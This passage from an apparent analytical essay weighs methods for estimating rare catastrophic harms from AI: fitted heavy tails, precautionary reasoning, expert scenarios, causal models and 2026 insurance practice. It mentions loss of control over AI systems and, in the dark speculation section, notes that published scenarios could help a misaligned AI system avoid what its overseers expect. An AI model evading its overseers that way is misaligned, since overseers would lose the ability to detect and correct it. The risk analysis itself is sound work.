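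The edges of the bands would move with the data. If ξ is 0.2, about 0.001% of harms larger than the current record would be more than ten times the record, compared with 5.6% if ξ is 0.8 and 30% if it is 1.9. A ratio of 10 is therefore a much longer extrapolation for a light tail. The ratio also depends on which harms are attributed to AI. Counting the theft of roughly $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 as an AI harm lowers the ratio for a $50 billion harm from about 2,000 to 8, so an analyst could move a claim into a better band by loosening the definition. The reviewer should apply the first check again before accepting the lower ratio.

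### The argument for precaution

Nassim Taleb and co-authors argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that doubt about a model is a reason for more caution when the possible outcome is ruin, a loss that allows no recovery. They reason that more uncertainty widens the distribution of outcomes and so makes extreme harm more likely. This increase can be important when the tail is heavy, because the starting probability is much higher than with a thin tail, where a rise from 10^−40 to 10^−30 is still negligible. They conclude that people who distrust climate models should favour more precautionary climate policies.

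The example record supports the mathematical part. If the analyst gives equal weight to ξ values of 0.44, 0.8 and 1.16, the average frequency of events above $50 billion is once in 4,100 years, about 12 times the original estimate. Nearly all of that average comes from the heaviest tail, because a model that gives a much higher frequency can raise the average many times over even when its weight is small. Other kinds of doubt can lower the estimate, but usually by less, because a model that gives a lower frequency can reduce the average only in proportion to its weight. Giving the lognormal half the weight, for example, only halves the frequency.

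Applying this to AI policy is harder. A $50 billion loss is less than 0.2% of US annual output, so it would not ruin the country. The argument is strongest for catastrophes that threaten civilisation, but these are even further outside the data. A heavy tail in fraud losses is poor evidence about AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control over AI systems. The case for precaution against those harms has to rest mainly on how they could happen.

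Taleb's argument supports spending more on prevention than the best estimate alone would justify, but it can't determine how much more, or whether the money should go to security, testing or slower deployment. Precautions have costs and may create risks of their own, so an official who accepts that uncertainty favours caution may still need other evidence to choose a policy.

### False authority and convenient numbers

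Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when officials use them to compare risks or allocate resources. An estimate of "once in 48,000 years" sounds like a measurement, but it rests mostly on assumptions about harms nobody has observed.

An analyst can also choose the estimate that suits a client. Without falsifying any data in the opening table, a developer could defend the $2 million threshold and report an estimate of once in 12 million years, while a campaigner could defend $250,000 and report once in 2,700 years. The Basel Committee had a similar problem with its 99.9% capital rule, where banks used different methods and their results were hard to compare.

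Both criticisms are convincing against a single figure, but an estimate without numbers still depends on judgement. An assessor who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" has also decided which harms count and how far the past applies, and readers have less chance to see how. The EU code of practice allows both qualitative scores, such as "moderate", and numerical ranges for probability and damage. A full set of results across thresholds and models is harder to manipulate than a word or a single number, especially if the analyst chose the set in advance.

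The code also requires developers to add a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. In this example, the margin would have to be about 650 times the estimate just to cover the sampling error in ξ at $50 billion. A margin of two or three times, which might look prudent, would be far too small.

### Whether a low estimate can reassure

A team of physicists led by Wit Busza studied the risk that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Under one set of assumptions, they put the probability below 1 in 5,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Adrian Kent criticised their analysis. The team then lowered the bound to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew its judgement about what risk was acceptable. Even the lower bound is hardly reassuring, because a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people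 would mean 160,000 expected deaths.

There is a more general reason to distrust very low estimates. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that its main argument is correct. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the example fit uses the wrong kind of tail, and that harms above $50 billion would then happen once in 1,000 years. The combined frequency is about once in 8,400 years, and 84% of it comes from the possibility that the fit is wrong.

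*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. It suggests a 1-in-10 or 1-in-100 chance of an error in the safety assessment, and that chance makes up most of its upper bound on the risk. The actual risk could be lower, because a faulty safety argument does not make disaster certain. To estimate it, someone still has to judge how likely disaster would be if the argument failed.

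Some critics say this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can disprove that dropping a pencil will cause a catastrophe. *Probing the Improbable* replies that even a 90% chance that its own method is wrong would lower the risk estimate by no more than a factor of ten, because the higher estimate would keep a weight of 10%. A simpler reply is that people have dropped pencils countless times and understand what happens, so the probability of disaster is tiny even if one safety argument is flawed, whereas advanced AI systems have no comparable history.

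A low estimate can be reassuring when the question is limited. An insurer that pays at most $10 million per claim can use a fit to the range below that amount, provided many claims won't arrive together. For rarer harms, a low estimate is reassuring only if the whole range of estimates is acceptable and separate evidence shows that no other process could cause the harm. A fitted tail can't meet those conditions at a ratio in the hundreds. Finding no dangerous process among 25 exceedances doesn't help much, since the 3/n bound still allows up to 0.6 such events a year. Reassurance has to come from something else, such as a tested safeguard that makes the harm physically difficult.

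### Lookalike distributions

Perrier's proposal to borrow data from a comparable non-AI process leads to a "lookalike" distribution. If T is the outcome for the familiar system and Z is an extreme AI failure, it is

F(t) = (1 − ε) F_T(t) + ε F_Z(t)

where experts choose both ε, the probability of an extreme failure, and the ξ of Z's heavy tail. A second version starts by assuming that AI performs exactly like the system it replaces, then refits the distribution as data arrive and tests whether it still fits.

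Perrier demonstrates the approach with an imaginary delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Warehouse robots reduce the average picking time from 10 units to 8, but have a 2% chance of a failure drawn from a power law. Perrier simulates the whole business in two ways, once by linking the three stages through correlations (a copula) and once by moving the system between working and failed states (a Markov chain). The table compares the business without AI to the business with AI at every stage. The last column shows the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

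| Simulation | AI use | Average outcome | Chance of a large loss | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations | none | 13.0 | 17% | 50 |
| Correlations | all stages | 11.8 | 5% | 63 |
| Working and failed states | none | 39.6 | 4% | 130 |
| Working and failed states | all stages | 43.9 | 11% | 211 |

A large loss is one above 30 in the first simulation and above 100 in the second. In the first, AI makes large losses less common but the worst ones more severe. In the second, AI makes large losses more common, the worst ones more severe, and the average loss higher. The conclusion therefore depends as much on the assumptions about how failures spread as on the borrowed distributions.

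The inputs also need checking. In the AI forecasting stage, the errors meant to be extreme average about 3.7, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10. The "extreme" errors are usually smaller than the ordinary ones, so this part of the model does not represent the rare failures Perrier had in mind.

New data would correct ε slowly. If ε is 2%, an operator needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one extreme failure, and far more to learn how severe such failures are. Until then, the estimate mainly reflects which process the assessor considered similar and what the experts believed about its worst failures. The estimate can still be useful for comparing ways to introduce AI if the conclusions hold across several plausible choices.

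### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues start with harms that have not happened. In a process they call dark speculation, one group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each. An agency combines these estimates with those for observed events, publishes the results and commissions another scenario.

The template is an exercise that the US Treasury already runs for terrorism insurance. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the amount of explosive and the wind speed. Insurers estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and injured workers. The detail lets them check which policies would pay, which they couldn't do if they were asked only about "a terrorist attack".

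Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst misses by relying on observed events. Let λ be the annual frequency of an imagined catastrophe, m its average loss and π the probability that the analyst considers it anyway. The analyst's expected annual loss is then too low by an average of

(1 − π) λ m

A scenario that costs $50 billion and has a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $100 million a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of considering it would underestimate the total expected loss by an average of $75 million a year. That is more than the $55 million a year the example fit gives for all harms above $1 million. But the 1-in-500 figure is invented, and in a real exercise it would come from the underwriters' judgement.

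Keeping the writers and underwriters separate should limit one source of exaggeration. Writers have reason to invent dramatic events, and underwriters may find it easier to give a very low probability to a story they did not write. This works only if the underwriters are good at judging unprecedented events. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the process can make estimates worse if the underwriters are more anxious than the writers. They also warn officials against adopting the strictest possible rules just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

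The mathematical case for the method relies on favourable assumptions. It assumes the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average zero, although no catastrophe has occurred to check their estimates against. It requires the average loss to be finite, which excludes tails with ξ of 1 or more. The basic model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, but real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness.

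Dark speculation would still have limits even with better mathematics. Writers may keep producing scenarios that resemble familiar ones, and a group that has studied many scenarios may underestimate what it still hasn't imagined. Publishing scenarios could help criminals, or help a misaligned AI system avoid the behaviour its overseers expect. Dark speculation is better suited to finding missing causes than to estimating their probabilities. It can also reveal a point where someone could stop the harm, which is useful even if nobody trusts the loss estimate.

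### Causal scenario models

A causal scenario model divides the path to a harm into steps and estimates each one. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues in which analysts start with representative scenarios and estimate how each would unfold without AI. They then use test results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each step, and combine these estimates into an overall risk. Researchers have applied the method to nine cybersecurity risks.

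Take a ransomware attack on small businesses. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and the chances of reaching an employee, gaining access and encrypting the files are 50%, 20% and 10%. The expected number of successful attacks is

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 10

If AI makes each step 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the number rises to about 34. In the same model, a defence that halves the success rate at any one step halves the total.

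Errors multiply too, so if each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. The steps may also depend on one another, since an AI system that writes convincing messages may be good at finding software flaws. Analysts have to decide which scenarios represent the many possible attacks and how success in a test translates into success against a real company. For rare, severe harms, they may need experts to estimate the probabilities, and Ziosi and colleagues say researchers still know little about how well this works for advanced AI.

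Investigators can test parts of a causal model before a catastrophe, which is its main advantage over a fitted tail. They can measure how often employees open fraudulent messages or how quickly a company restores its files. They have no similar way to test the part of a GPD that extends beyond the past losses it was fitted to. But a causal model of successful attacks still needs a distribution for the damage, and if that distribution has a heavy tail, the estimate again depends on extrapolating beyond the data.

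### How insurers treat AI catastrophe in 2026

Insurers have to decide what to cover before these methods are reliable. Trout and colleagues argue that the usual approach, offering limited cover and expanding it as loss data accumulate, will not work for AI agents because the technology changes too quickly. A model based on past claims will describe systems and uses that customers have already replaced. They recommend pricing each policy partly on tests of the customer's AI system, adjusted for safeguards, sector and the risk that many customers have losses at once.

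They also see signs that the largest possible loss is rising. Their examples go from an invented airline refund policy in 2022 to the solar company's lawsuit and wrongful-death cases in 2025, some of which could settle for tens of millions of dollars. They add that AI capabilities are improving faster than reliability, and Anthropic's Mythos models can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

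The capability evidence is more persuasive than the list of cases. A few selected lawsuits can't establish a trend, and the reported $35 million voice-cloning fraud happened in 2020, before any of them. The largest loss also tends to grow with the number of incidents. Under a power law, the typical maximum of n events rises in proportion to n^ξ. Trout and colleagues' incident index roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, so with a ξ of 0.8 the largest loss in a year would typically triple even if the tail stayed the same. They are right that an insurer shouldn't use the past maximum as a limit, but their examples don't show that ξ has increased.

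Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited catastrophe cover for losses below $50 billion and "virtually none" for losses above that. They compare the lower range with the 2024 CrowdStrike software failure, which cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars, and the higher range with the attacks of 11 September 2001 (about $150 billion) and COVID-19 (about $20 trillion). The $50 billion threshold is a rule of thumb about how much loss private markets can bear and how closely claims would be linked. It does not come from a fitted tail or mark a change in how often harms occur.

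A policy limit caps the loss on one policy, but a single faulty AI model could trigger many policies at once. If it triggered a thousand policies with limits of $50 million each, insurers could owe up to $50 billion. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and identify dependence on a few models as the clearest new obstacle to insurance. Their comparison relies mainly on public descriptions of what insurers cover, which may not match what they would pay.

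The comparison suggests that insurers are dividing AI risk by cause. Some cover false answers, declining model performance or deepfake fraud, while others exclude AI from general policies. But according to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in policies that neither priced nor excluded AI risk. An insurer with such policies may not know how much it could lose, whatever tail it fits to past claims.

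For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could insure one another through a jointly owned company, investors could buy catastrophe bonds, and governments could cover losses beyond private capacity. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance, and most of the report's proposals would enlarge that market, so readers may suspect self-interest. That suspicion applies less to the argument for public money, because there Trout and colleagues concede that private insurers can't carry the risk.

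An AI law modeled on US nuclear law could settle who pays for a catastrophe without a reliable estimate of how often catastrophes happen. Under the Price-Anderson Act, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. But a government that wanted to charge AI developers for covering its share would still have to price the risk in the part of the tail where there are no data.
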